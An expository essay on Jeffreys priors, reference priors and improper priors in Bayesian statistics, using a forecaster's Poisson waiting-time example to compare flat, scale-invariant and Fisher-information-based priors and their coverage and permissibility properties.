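# Jeffreys priors and reference priors: what they offer a forecaster who wants to start from ignorance

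## Why does a flat prior not express ignorance?

Jeffreys priors and reference priors are starting points for Bayesian inference that come from a formula instead of from someone's opinion. Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief and revises that belief as data come in, so it needs an initial belief. Since the eighteenth century, people have disagreed about what that belief should be when they know almost nothing about the quantity in question. The oldest proposal is to spread belief evenly over the possibilities. The physicist Harold Jeffreys published an alternative in 1946, and the statistician José Bernardo proposed another in 1979, which he later developed with James Berger.

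A small example shows most of what is wrong with the flat prior, the oldest proposal. Suppose an event happens at random moments, with the same chance in any year as in any other. Statisticians call this pattern a Poisson process. It is described by a single number, the rate λ, which is the expected number of events per year. The average wait for the next event is 1/λ, so a rate of 0.1 per year means an average wait of ten years. A blog post, *The Bus Stop Problems* (2013), describes a stranger who arrives at a bus stop in an unfamiliar part of town, where buses come as a Poisson process at a rate the stranger doesn't know.

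What the stranger believes about λ before watching the road is the prior. Now suppose a time t goes by with no bus. For any particular λ, the probability of a wait that long is e^(−λt), and this probability, taken as a function of λ, is the likelihood. High rates make a long empty wait improbable, so they lose credibility. The belief that results is the posterior:

posterior(λ) ∝ likelihood(λ) × prior(λ)

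The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; one rescales the right-hand side so that the total probability is 1. The dispute is about how to choose the prior, which the formula takes as an input but does not determine.

### Spreading belief evenly

The classic advice for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which Keynes named in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). It says that alternatives are equally probable for someone who knows no reason to favour one over another. The idea is much older. Keynes credits it to James Bernoulli, and Laplace defined probability by counting cases about which we are "equally undecided".

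Assigning equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish works well for dice, but Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that we have positive physical grounds for thinking each face is equally likely. Keynes shows what can go wrong without such grounds, using the example of a book whose colour we don't know. If we have no reason to prefer red or not red, red gets a probability of one half. By the same argument, so do black and blue, and the three probabilities add up to one and a half. We can't avoid this by applying indifference only to the finest division of the possibilities, because colours form a continuum, which has no finest division.

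For continuous quantities such as rates and waiting times, people usually read the principle as calling for a flat prior, which puts equal probability on intervals of equal length.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the average wait for some event lies between 1 and 100 years, and knows nothing else about it. What is the chance that the average wait is under 10 years? With a flat prior on the wait, the answer is the share of the range that lies below 10:

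(10 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 9/99, or about 9%.

But she could just as well have thought about the rate. An average wait between 1 and 100 years is a rate between 0.01 and 1 per year, and a wait under 10 years is a rate above 0.1. With a flat prior on the rate, the chance is

(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.01) = 0.9/0.99, or about 91%.

The forecaster might also feel unsure of the wait's order of magnitude and put a flat prior on its logarithm. The ranges from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 each span a factor of ten, so each has a 50% chance.

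She has the same information in all three cases and asks the same question. The gap arises because a probability density is probability per unit, and re-expressing the unknown stretches some parts of its range and squeezes others. Rates between 0.5 and 1 per year make up about half of the possible rates, so a flat prior on the rate gives them about half of the probability. Those rates correspond to average waits of one to two years, so the same prior puts about half of its probability on one year of the 99-year range of possible waits.

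The general rule, which holds for any one-to-one change of variable, multiplies the density by the local stretching factor. Writing τ for the average wait, so that λ = 1/τ:

p(τ) = p(λ) × |dλ/dτ| = p(λ) × 1/τ²

A flat prior on the rate λ has the constant density 1/0.99. The same prior gives the wait τ = 1/λ a density of 1/(0.99 τ²), which is ten thousand times higher at τ = 1 than at τ = 100. A flat prior on the logarithm of the rate gives densities proportional to 1/λ for the rate and 1/τ for the wait.

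With enough data, the difference becomes negligible. The table gives the chance that the average wait is under 10 years, before any data, after 10 years with no events, and after 200 years with 20 events.

| Flat prior on | Median wait before data | Before data | After 10 years, no event | After 200 years, 20 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 50.5 years | 9% | 2% | 38% |
| Logarithm of the wait | 10 years | 50% | 12% | 47% |
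| Rate | 2 years | 91% | 41% | 56% |

The last column is a deliberately hard case, since twenty events in 200 years is one every ten years, exactly the threshold in the question. Even so, the three answers have moved fairly close together, whereas after a quiet decade they still differ by a factor of twenty. Kass and Wasserman (1996) make the same distinction in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, a long review of the field. They think it dangerous to trust any default prior with small samples but find the usual rules reasonable with large ones. Someone forecasting an event with no precedent, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities), has about the smallest sample there is.

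### Attempts to rescue the principle

Keynes took his version of this problem from Johannes von Kries, who published it in 1886. Suppose we know that the specific volume of a substance, its volume per unit of mass, lies between 1 and 3. By indifference, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. Its density is the reciprocal, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. Indifference about density puts the halfway point at 2/3, which corresponds to a specific volume of 1½. The specific volume is then as likely to lie between 1 and 1½ as between 1½ and 3, which contradicts the first result. Keynes adds that a suitable function of the volume can make any value in the range the halfway point. Likewise, one could make the forecaster's ten years the halfway point, or three years, or eighty.

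A. Nitsche, a critic of von Kries, proposed choosing the variable physically, by counting the smallest intervals anyone can distinguish and treating them as equally likely. Keynes granted that this might sometimes give the correct result, but objected that it could be just another system of measurement, as conventional as volume or density. He instead restricted the principle of indifference to cases that meet certain conditions, and thought that a point on a line divided into equal segments met them. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, replied that the argument for the line also applies to a density between 1 and 3, and then to the specific volume between 1/3 and 1. Densities from 1 to 2 have probability one half if the prior is flat on density, but three quarters if it is flat on specific volume. I don't think any such restriction can work as long as it leaves both variables equally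 eligible.

The problem is the instruction "be flat", because two people who follow it with the same information can end up at 9% and 91%. Each of the three priors on the waiting time is a consistent set of beliefs, and someone who really thinks that short waits are far more likely than long ones could reasonably hold the flat prior on the rate. Once she has settled on a prior, the change-of-variables rule translates it correctly into any other terms.

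### What a better rule would have to do

A forecaster wants a rule that turns what she knows into a single prior, so that her answer doesn't depend on whether she is asked "how often?" or "how long?". People describe this wish in several ways, often switching between three different demands.

One demand on a rule for choosing priors is that it give the same answer in every parameterization, for example whether the unknown is expressed as a rate λ or as a wait τ = 1/λ. If the rule gives p(λ) when applied to the rate and q(τ) when applied separately to the wait, the two priors should express the same beliefs, so that q(τ) = p(1/τ)/τ², even if their formulas look quite different. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), says that we cannot have invariance of form under all changes of parameter, and that we want invariance of content instead. Bernardo goes further in *Non-informative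 priors do not exist*, a dialogue published by Irony and Singpurwalla (1997), where he says that nobody should seriously consider a proposal that fails this test.

Requiring a rule to give the same answer however the question is worded excludes less than it seems to. The rule "convert everything to a rate, then use a flat prior" gives 91% under every wording, so it passes. "Convert everything to a waiting time, then use a flat prior" also passes, but gives 9%. Neither is sensible as a general rule, since each just picks one variable to treat as flat. Even among serious proposals, Jeffreys's is not the only one that passes, as Kass and Wasserman note.

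A different demand is for **the same answer in every unit of measurement**. If all this means is that switching from years to months should change nothing, the three flat priors already comply: a range of 12 to 1,200 months still gives a 9% chance of a wait under 120 months. Jaynes wanted more. He imagined two observers of one Poisson process whose watches run at different speeds, so that one observer's rate is q times the other's. Neither knows anything about the time scale of the process. Since their states of knowledge are the same, Jaynes argued, they must use the same prior function f, and since they are watching the same process, their beliefs must agree. Together these conditions require

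f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q,

and the solution is f(λ) ∝ 1/λ, the scale-invariant prior. This is the prior that is flat on the logarithm. It gives waits of 1 to 10 years the same weight as waits of 10 to 100, because a tenfold change of unit turns one interval into the other.

The scale-invariant prior also keeps its form when one squares the unknown, takes a root or takes the reciprocal, which was Jeffreys's main reason for using it on positive quantities well before his general rule. That is why a prior flat on the logarithm gave the forecaster 50% whether she started from the rate or from the wait. But forecasters often think in terms of the probability that the event happens within a year, 1 − e^(−λ), which is not a power of the rate. In the example, this probability runs from about 1% to 63%, and a prior flat on its logarithm puts the chance of an average wait under 10 years at 46%. The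 gap from 50% is small here, but it shows that the rule of being flat on the logarithm can satisfy Jaynes's two observers and still depend on the parameterization.

Jaynes says that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to fix any prior. One must first list the changes that would leave the problem looking the same, and the prior follows from that list. He also conceded that nobody is ignorant of scale all the way from the atom to the galaxy. Our forecaster, for example, already knows that the wait is between 1 and 100 years. Jaynes thought that the argument still holds inside such a range, which seems right if she knows nothing beyond the two endpoints. Often she will know more, because people who give a range tend to believe the middle of it more than the edges.

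The last demand, and the one the word "ignorance" suggests, is for **no information in the prior**. I think no prior can meet it. Bernardo, whose own priors are often called "non-informative", tells Irony and Singpurwalla that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge", and that flat priors can be very informative. For example, someone who holds the even-handed-looking 50% should accept an even bet that the average wait is under ten years, which is a definite opinion about the world. Bernardo aims only for a prior that lets the data dominate the conclusion.

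Norton draws a more radical conclusion. He argues that if we have no grounds for anything, every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible deserves the same support. "The wait is under 2 years" and "the wait is under 50 years" would then have equal support, and so would each statement and its denial. Probabilities can't behave like that unless everything between 2 and 50 years has probability zero, so he concludes that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. I find this a more convincing account of ignorance than any flat prior. It is less help to someone who has to decide how much to spend preparing for the event, because that decision needs numbers that follow the rules of probability.

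Jeffreys came to care less about capturing ignorance. When the statistician L. J. Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys answered, "but who needs a definition?" According to Kass and Wasserman, he had come to see priors as conventions, like weights and measures, which an international body might settle by agreement. The rule he offered in 1946 uses the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the expected data distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown, and it gives the same answer in every parameterization. A forecaster who adopts it no longer has to choose between the rate, the wait and the logarithm, but it is unclear whether this settles what she should be ignorant about or whether she still has to decide that herself.

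## How does Jeffreys's rule give the same answer in every parameterization?

A flat prior gives equal probability to equal steps in whichever variable the forecaster uses. In *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, Jeffreys (1946) in effect measured the size of a step by how well the expected observations distinguish its endpoints. The Fisher information measures how well they distinguish nearby parameter values.

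### What Fisher information measures

Suppose someone plans to count the events of a Poisson process for one year. If the rate is λ, the probability of counting x events is λ^x e^(−λ)/x!, and its logarithm is

log p(x | λ) = x log λ − λ − log x!

If λ changes slightly, this number changes with slope x/λ − 1. With a rate of 2 and a count of 6, the slope is 2, so a somewhat higher rate would have made the count more probable. With a count of 1, the slope is −½, and a lower rate would have made it more probable. Over all the counts that a true rate of λ produces, the slopes average out to zero. What matters is how large they typically are, because large slopes mean that neighbouring rates give noticeably different probabilities to the same data. The Fisher information is the average squared slope:

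I(θ) = E[ (d log p(x | θ) / dθ)² ]

Here θ is any unknown parameter, and E is the average over data generated under θ. A Poisson count x has mean and variance λ, so the average of (x/λ − 1)² is λ/λ², and I(λ) = 1/λ.

More information means a more precise estimate. The usual estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the number of years n, and for large n its typical error is 1/√(nI), which here is √(λ/n). With 100 years of records, the typical error is 0.01 if the true rate is 0.01 per year and 0.1 if the true rate is 1 per year. A gap of 0.05 between two rates is therefore five typical errors when the true rate is 0.01, but only half of one when it is 1.

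Jeffreys's rule is to take the prior proportional to the square root of the information:

prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

For a planned count, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to λ^(−1/2). With several unknowns, the Fisher information is a matrix, and the rule uses the square root of its determinant.

### The proof for one unknown

Let φ be any smooth one-to-one re-expression of θ, as the average wait is of the rate. Renaming the unknown does not change the probability of the data, so only the slope changes, by the chain rule:

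d log p / dφ = (d log p / dθ) × (dθ/dφ)

Square both sides:

(d log p / dφ)² = (d log p / dθ)² × (dθ/dφ)²

Now average over the data. The last factor doesn't involve the data, so it comes outside the average:

I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)²

Then take square roots:

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

This is the rule for translating a probability density from θ to φ, so applying Jeffreys's rule to φ directly gives the same beliefs as applying it to θ and then translating.

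The forecaster who knows only that the average wait is between 1 and 100 years can check this. Suppose she plans to count events. Under the prior λ^(−1/2), the chance that the rate is above 0.1, so that the average wait is under ten years, is

(√1 − √0.1) / (√1 − √0.01) = 0.684/0.9, or about 76%.

If she starts from the wait τ = 1/λ instead, the information is I(τ) = τ × (1/τ²)² = 1/τ³ and the prior is τ^(−3/2). The chance of a wait under ten years is then

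(1 − 1/√10) / (1 − 1/√100) = 0.684/0.9,

which is 76% again. She also gets 76% if she works with the probability of at least one event within a year. The prior that is flat on the logarithm failed that test.

### Five models

To work out any Jeffreys prior, a forecaster writes down the log-probability of one observation, finds its slope, averages the square of the slope and takes the square root.

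**A yes-or-no trial.** Let x be 1 for a success, which has probability p, and 0 for a failure. This is the Bernoulli model. The log-probability is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p), and its slope simplifies to (x − p)/(p(1 − p)). Since x has variance p(1 − p), the information is 1/(p(1 − p)) and the prior is

prior(p) ∝ p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2).

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It has the same effect as having already seen half a success and half a failure, and it puts more weight near 0 and 1 than a flat prior does. It gives a 20% chance that p is below 10%, compared with 10% under the flat prior.

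The odds o = p/(1 − p) are a good check because a flat prior on the odds is very different from a flat prior on p. In terms of the odds, the log-probability is x log o − log(1 + o), its slope is x/o − 1/(1 + o), and the average squared slope is 1/(o(1 + o)²). Taking the square root, Jeffreys's rule gives the prior 1/(√o (1 + o)). Converting the earlier prior on p gives the same result, since 1/√(p(1 − p)) equals (1 + o)/√o, and multiplying by dp/do = 1/(1 + o)² gives 1/(√o (1 + o)). A p below 10% corresponds to odds below 1/9, and both priors give this range a probability of 20%.

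The wait t until the next event of a Poisson process has the exponential density λe^(−λt). The log density, log λ − λt, has slope 1/λ − t with respect to λ. The information is the variance of this slope, which equals the variance of the wait, 1/λ². The prior is the square root of the information, 1/λ, which is the scale-invariant prior that Jaynes derived from his two observers. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, gives 1/τ as the corresponding prior for the mean wait τ.

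For the mean μ of a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, the slope of the log-likelihood is (x − μ)/σ². The average square of this slope is 1/σ², which doesn't depend on μ, so Jeffreys's rule gives a flat prior.

For the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution with known mean μ, the slope of the log-likelihood is (x − μ)²/σ³ − 1/σ. The squared deviation (x − μ)² has variance 2σ⁴, so the information is 2/σ² and the prior is proportional to 1/σ.

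| Observation | Unknown | Fisher information | Jeffreys prior | Flat in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no trial | Probability p | 1/(p(1 − p)) | p^(−1/2)(1 − p)^(−1/2) | arcsin √p |
| Poisson count in a year | Rate λ | 1/λ | λ^(−1/2) | √λ |
| Exponential wait | Rate λ | 1/λ² | 1/λ | log λ |
| Normal value, σ known | Mean μ | 1/σ² | Constant | μ |
| Normal value, μ known | Standard deviation σ | 2/σ² | 1/σ | log σ |

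Only the Bernoulli prior has finite total mass over the unknown's full range. The rate λ appears twice with different priors because Jeffreys's rule depends on whether one plans to count events or time them.

The last column gives the variable in which the Fisher information is constant. According to Kass and Wasserman, the statisticians Box and Tiao used such variables in 1973 to motivate Jeffreys's rule. In such a variable, different data shift the likelihood curve left or right but barely change its shape, so they thought a flat prior was natural there. The shape rarely stays exactly the same. Kass later showed that, for an unknown that can take any real value, this happens only in the normal and gamma families, provided that the range of possible data doesn't depend on the unknown.

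### Counting the distributions that data can tell apart

Jeffreys did not reach his rule through slopes. As Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys' Theory of Probability revisited*, explain, he started from two ways of measuring how much two probability distributions differ. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of their densities point by point. The other measure, a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly the strength of evidence that one observation gives on average for the true distribution over the other. Both compare the distributions themselves, so it makes no difference whether one labels them by rate or by wait. For two neighbouring values, θ and θ + dθ, the Kullback–Leibler measure is approximately

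I(θ) (dθ)²

and the squared Hellinger distance is a quarter of that. The quantity √I(θ) dθ therefore behaves like a small length, and Jeffreys's prior gives equal probability to stretches of equal length.

One can read this length as a count of distinguishable rates. Suppose the forecaster has a century of records, and call two rates distinguishable if they are at least one typical error apart. About 4.3 steps of that size fit between rates of 0.01 and 0.1, and about 13.7 fit between 0.1 and 1. The higher range has 76% of the steps, the same probability that the Jeffreys prior gave it. With ten thousand years of records, each range would have ten times as many steps, so the higher range would still have 76% of them.

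This comes close to Nitsche's count of the smallest distinguishable intervals, which Keynes thought might be as conventional as any other scale. Jeffreys's version answers part of that objection, because the step size depends on the statistical model rather than on anyone's eyesight. But it is still unclear why a forecaster should believe more strongly in a range of rates just because counting events would resolve it more finely. Kass makes a more modest claim, summarized by Kass and Wasserman, that lengths based on Fisher information are a sensible way to generalize the even spread that makes flat priors attractive, and that the resulting prior can stand in for knowledge that is hard to write down precisely.

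### Coverage and coding

Another defence of the rule is based on how often its conclusions would be right. Suppose a Bayesian sees a single wait of t years and uses the 1/λ prior. Her posterior for the rate is te^(−λt), which gives 95% probability to rates below 3.00/t. If she repeated the exercise many times with the same true rate, this bound would hold whenever λt was below 3.00. Since λt has the same distribution for every λ, that would happen in exactly 95% of cases, a frequency statisticians call the bound's coverage. With a flat prior on the rate, the 95% bound would be 4.74/t and would hold 99% of the time, so it would be looser than she claims.

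Exact agreement like this is unusual, but an approximate version holds widely. Kass and Wasserman report that Welch and Peers showed this in 1963 for models with one unknown. As the number of observations n grows, the gap between the stated probability of a one-sided bound and its coverage shrinks like 1/√n for an ordinary prior and like 1/n for Jeffreys's. Going from 100 to 400 observations halves the gap for an ordinary prior and cuts it to a quarter for Jeffreys's. Ghosh adds that, for well-behaved models, Jeffreys's is the only prior that achieves this faster rate. He explains the result informally using the variable in which the information is constant. Estimates of that variable scatter around the truth with a fixed spread, so the problem resembles estimating a normal mean, where a flat prior gives exact coverage.

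In some problems, no prior brings the agreement to the next order of accuracy. Ghosh's example is the correlation between two normal variables with known means and variances. All of these approximations describe large samples, so we can learn little from them about someone waiting for a first event. According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys noticed that his answers often agreed with Fisher's but did not use the agreement to justify his priors.

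Clarke and Barron's result, which Kass and Wasserman date to 1994, is about the worst case. Imagine someone who must give probabilities to a series of observations without knowing θ, and who pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Data compression works the same way, because an efficient code gives short strings to probable data and long strings to improbable data. With n observations, she pays more than someone who knows θ by about

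½ log(n / 2πe) + log( √I(θ) / prior(θ) )

The choice of prior affects only the second term. If the prior is proportional to √I(θ), this term is the same for every θ. Any other prior must have a lower density than Jeffreys's somewhere, since both have a total probability of one, and the penalty is larger there. So for large n, Jeffreys's prior makes the worst-case penalty as small as possible, provided θ stays away from the edges of its range.

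For a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads, the second term is 1.65 bits under Jeffreys's prior, whatever p is. Under a flat prior it is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 3.3 bits if p is 1%. The flat prior is the better choice for anyone who expects a roughly fair coin. Minimizing the worst case makes most sense against an opponent who picks p to do the most harm, and forecasters usually don't face one.

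### Other rules that pass the same test

Jeffreys's rule is not the only one that gives the same answer in every parameterization. Ghosh looks for the prior that the data are expected to change most, using several measures of change. Most of them give Jeffreys's prior, but the chi-square distance gives a different one, which Ghosh proves also follows the change-of-variables rule. For a Bernoulli trial it is Beta(1/4, 1/4), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than Jeffreys's prior does. For a Poisson count, his formula gives λ^(−3/4), although the paper prints the exponent as −1/4, which doesn't agree with the Bernoulli result for small probabilities. With λ^(−3/4), the forecaster's probability that the average wait is under ten years is 64%, whether she works with rates or with waits.

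Hartigan (1964), in *Invariant Prior Distributions*, had already found that invariance arguments rarely determine a prior exactly. A rule that statisticians usually credit to him fixes the slope of the log-prior from the first and second derivatives of the log-probability ℓ:

d log prior(θ) / dθ = − E[ℓ′ℓ″] / E[ℓ″]

If one re-expresses θ, the right-hand side changes by exactly the amount that a density requires, so this rule is invariant too. For the Bernoulli model,

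E[ℓ″] = −1/(p(1 − p)) and E[ℓ′ℓ″] = 1/(1 − p)² − 1/p²,

which makes the right-hand side (2p − 1)/(p(1 − p)). The prior with that slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed in 1932. Jeffreys thought Haldane's prior gave far too much weight to the extremes. For a Poisson count, the rule gives 1/λ, and the forecaster is back at 50%.

She now has three invariant rules, one model and one planned set of observations, and the answers are 76%, 64% and 50%. To choose Jeffreys's rule, she needs a further reason, such as coverage, the worst case or the geometry. A theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov strengthens the geometric reason. He proved that, up to a constant factor, the length based on Fisher information is the only one of its kind that stays the same when one replaces the data by a summary that loses nothing relevant to the unknown. According to *On obtaining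 invariant prior distributions* (1993), Jeffreys's prior is likewise invariant to how one expresses the data as well as the unknown. But Chentsov's theorem is about lengths, so it can help her choose a prior only if she accepts that a prior should come from a length.

Jaynes derived priors without using lengths, by a method he called transformation groups. His argument from two observers with different watches is one case. By the same method, two people who measure a normal mean from different zero points must both use a flat prior, and two who measure a standard deviation in different units must both use 1/σ. Jeffreys's rule gives the same priors in these cases and for the exponential wait. For a Poisson rate, Jaynes gets 1/λ even if the plan is to count events, because his argument uses only the unit of time.

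For the Bernoulli model, Jaynes also imagined a population whose opinions about p are as scattered as they could be, and who all receive the same piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Jaynes reasoned that a population in complete confusion should remain so, which means the distribution of opinions must stay the same when all the odds are multiplied. Only a density proportional to 1/o on the odds o does this, and in terms of p that is Haldane's prior again. The argument treats p as each person's probability of success. If p is instead a physical frequency, it is hard to see why evidence should multiply its odds by a common factor.

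The argument from units also depends on the choice to require strict equality in the condition f(λ) = q f(qλ). A constant factor in a prior cancels out in the posterior, so one might require only that the two sides be proportional. Every power of λ then qualifies, including Jeffreys's λ^(−1/2), the flat prior on the rate and the flat prior on the wait. Kass and Wasserman note that this weaker requirement allows many more priors and refer to Hartigan for the details.

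### From one correct prior to a convention

The referees of Jeffreys's 1946 paper said little about this. Whittaker (1945) complained to the Royal Society that the manuscript was full of deletions and additions, and thought it disrespectful to submit it in that state. He was not greatly impressed, but he admitted that he didn't know the subject well enough and made no definite recommendation. Aitken (1945) recommended publication. He found the mathematics sound enough, but Jeffreys's point of view was so remote from his own that he could offer no useful comments, and he promised not to let his prejudice stand in the way. Aitken (1937), reviewing another paper by Jeffreys, had already described himself as "incapacitated from believing in prior probability distributions of parameters".

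Jeffreys applied the rule selectively. His older recipe, as Kass and Wasserman describe it, was a flat prior for an unknown on a bounded interval or the whole line, and 1/σ for a positive one. The general rule agrees with that recipe for the last three models in the table and disagrees for the first two. Robert and colleagues recount that in *Theory of Probability* Jeffreys first used 1/λ for the Poisson rate. When his general rule later gave λ^(−1/2), he remarked that such rules provide a starting point. For the correlation between two normal variables, he could not say in the end that the new prior was better than a flat one. Robert and colleagues find it curious that he had a consistent, widely applicable principle and still went back to the older forms when its results differed too much from common practice.

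Jeffreys's view of what a prior is also changed. In the first edition of *Scientific Inference* (1931), he wrote that given data support a proposition to only one degree, and that anyone who assigns a different probability "is simply wrong". Kass and Wasserman found that the second edition (1957) omits this passage. By then he regarded priors as conventions, and in 1955 he had allowed that many methods might prove equally good. He still used the principle of indifference to represent ignorance between two hypotheses, and he kept looking for the best rule for each kind of problem.

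Kass and Wasserman compare a prior chosen by convention to the default setting of a computer program, which people use when they don't know enough to set it themselves. Several rules are invariant, but that matters less for a convention, which has to be workable and shared but doesn't have to be unique. The forecaster can report her 76% as the standard answer for a planned count of events, and others can reproduce it, but she can't claim that anyone who starts from 64% or 50% has made a mistake.

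## When can a prior with infinite total mass be used?

The forecaster's 76% rested on her belief that the average wait lies between 1 and 100 years. Suppose she drops that range because she can't defend either endpoint. Jeffreys's prior for a planned count, λ^(−1/2), then has to cover every rate from zero upwards. Its total mass up to a rate L is

∫₀^L λ^(−1/2) dλ = 2√L,

which grows without limit as L does, so no constant factor can bring the total to one. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Jeffreys's rule often produces one because the scale along which it spreads weight evenly is often infinitely long. For counts and waits, √λ and log λ have no upper end, whereas arcsin √p for a yes-or-no trial stops at π/2, so that prior has a finite total.

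An improper prior lets a forecaster compare two finite ranges, such as average waits of 1 to 10 years and of 10 to 100 years. But the scale-invariant prior 1/λ can't give a probability that the average wait is under ten years, because it puts infinite weight on both sides of ten years.

### Getting a proper posterior

If the likelihood falls off fast enough, its product with the prior has a finite total even when the prior doesn't, and one can rescale it into a proper posterior, with a total of one. The condition is

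∫ p(x | θ) × prior(θ) dθ < ∞.

For a single observed wait of t years and the prior 1/λ, the product is e^(−λt), which has a finite total of 1/t, so the posterior is proper. Berger, Bernardo and Sun write in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that an improper prior from Jeffreys's rule "virtually always" leads to a proper posterior. But the prior 1/λ doesn't give a proper posterior when no event has happened yet, as in forecasts of AGI.

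A finite total doesn't by itself justify the answer. Bayes's theorem is a statement about probabilities, and an improper prior doesn't supply any.

An improper prior is usually justified as a stand-in for a proper prior on a very wide range. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) explains that real quantities have bounds, but people often know only that the bounds are far apart. Leaving the bounds out does no harm if every very wide range would lead to nearly the same posterior.

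The forecaster can check this for a wait of 10 years. With the prior 1/λ, her posterior is 10e^(−10λ). If she had allowed only rates between 0.0001 and 100 per year, the posterior would have been the same curve with its two ends cut off and the rest scaled up so that the total probability is still 1. The two ends hold 0.1% of the probability, so the bounds hardly matter.

Berger and colleagues prove that this works quite generally. They measure the mismatch between the two posteriors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is simply

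−log(1 − share of the posterior cut off).

For any data set with a proper posterior, the share of posterior probability outside a finite range shrinks to zero as the range grows to cover all possible values. At first sight, this seems to justify almost any improper prior.

How wide the range must be depends on the data. A range that is ample for a wait of 10 years would cut off more than 99.99% of the posterior for a wait of 100,000 years. Widening the range fixes that case, but even longer waits would cause the same problem. So Berger and colleagues also require the mismatch, averaged over the data that the prior on the bounded range would predict, to go to zero as the range grows. They call a prior permissible if it gives a proper posterior for every possible data set and meets this condition for at least one sequence of growing ranges.

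The prior 1/λ is permissible for an exponential wait because cutting off its ends matters only for waits that point to rates near one end of the range. Such waits make up a shrinking share of the total as the range grows on the logarithmic scale.

### When the average mismatch does not vanish

The flat prior fails this test in a model that Fraser, Monette and Ng published in 1985. The unknown θ is a positive whole number, and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or θ/2 rounded down (or 1 if θ is 1). If θ is 10, x is 20, 21 or 5.

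Only three values of θ could have produced an observed x: 2x, 2x + 1 and half of x rounded down. Under a flat prior each has posterior probability 1/3, so the set {2x, 2x + 1} has posterior probability 2/3. But when θ is 10, this set is {40, 41}, {42, 43} or {10, 11}, depending on x, and only {10, 11} contains 10. The same is true for every θ above 1, so a set with posterior probability 2/3 contains the true value only a third of the time.

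Raising a bound on θ doesn't bring the bounded flat prior's answers closer, on average, to those of the unbounded one. Suppose θ is at most a million and x turns out to be 600,000. The two larger candidates, 1,200,000 and 1,200,001, are out of range, so θ must be 300,000. Without the bound, the flat prior gives 300,000 a probability of only 1/3, and the mismatch is log 3. The same happens for every x above half a million, and half of all observations fall there. With a bound of a billion, the share is still half. Berger and colleagues report that the average mismatch tends to log 3, although counting the cases gives half of that.

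Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, explain the failure by writing the numbers in binary. The observation x is then θ with its last digit removed, or with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. There are twice as many eleven-digit binary numbers as ten-digit ones, so a flat prior on θ doubles its weight with each extra digit. It therefore heavily favours values of θ with more digits, even though x has more digits than θ two times out of three.

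The prior 1/θ gives each length about the same weight. For large x, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to half of x and 1/6 to each of the other two candidates, so the set that covers the truth a third of the time now has a posterior probability of about a third. Berger and colleagues report that this prior passes their average test.

They suspected from examples like this that a permissible prior could never produce such a contradiction, and Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié have now proved it. Their argument starts from the fact that a proper prior gives every event one overall probability, whether one averages over the data or over the parameter. So under such a prior, an event can't have a posterior probability of at least 2/3 for all data and a sampling probability of at most 1/3 for all parameter values. Any proper prior, bounded or not, must therefore give posteriors that differ from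 those of the flat prior by at least 1/3 on average, measured by the largest gap between the probabilities the two give to any one event.

### How much permissibility guarantees

The mismatch can vanish for one sequence of ranges but not for another. Berger and colleagues had suspected otherwise, but Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié give a counterexample. They use the prior 1 + e^θ for the mean θ of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. On a range from −20 to 20, the constant part contributes a mass of 40 and the exponential part about 485 million, so nearly all of the prior mass is near the upper end, where cutting off the range changes the posterior most. As these symmetric ranges grow, the average gap between the posteriors approaches about 0.52. If the lower end instead moves out much faster than the upper end, the constant part dominates and the gap goes to zero.

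The prior 1 + e^θ is therefore permissible, but only someone whose real range for θ is extremely lopsided can use it as shorthand. For every x, this prior gives θ a better than even chance of exceeding x, and the chance is about 84% when x is large, although x falls below θ exactly half of the time. Permissibility rules out a fixed gap between posterior probability and frequency, like the one between 2/3 and 1/3, but allows a gap that shrinks to zero for some data.

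A prior can also fail the test and still have perfect coverage. Berger and colleagues take an observation that exceeds θ by a random error whose tail is so long that one error in a hundred is larger than 10⁴³. A flat prior on θ gives intervals with exactly the right coverage, but no bounded range is wide compared with such errors, and the average mismatch is infinite on any range at least one unit long. They advise that in such a case one may have to work out the true bounds on θ.

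In their later chapter, Berger and colleagues require only that the posterior be proper, and they support this with the theorem about single data sets. The flat prior in Fraser, Monette and Ng's model meets this weaker condition, which is a good reason to keep the stricter test.

### A model where the posterior is never proper

For some models, a flat prior doesn't give a posterior, however much data there is. Suppose each observation is equally likely to come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ or from one with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1, and nobody knows which. With n observations, there is a 1 in 2ⁿ chance that none came from the distribution with mean θ, in which case the data carry no information about θ. The likelihood therefore stays above some positive number however far away θ is, so its total under a flat prior over an infinite range is infinite.

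Jeffreys's prior doesn't help. Berger and colleagues note that in this model it is lowest at θ = 0, so its posterior also has infinite total mass. They say this is very rare when there is only one unknown, and that no natural objective prior exists for the problem.

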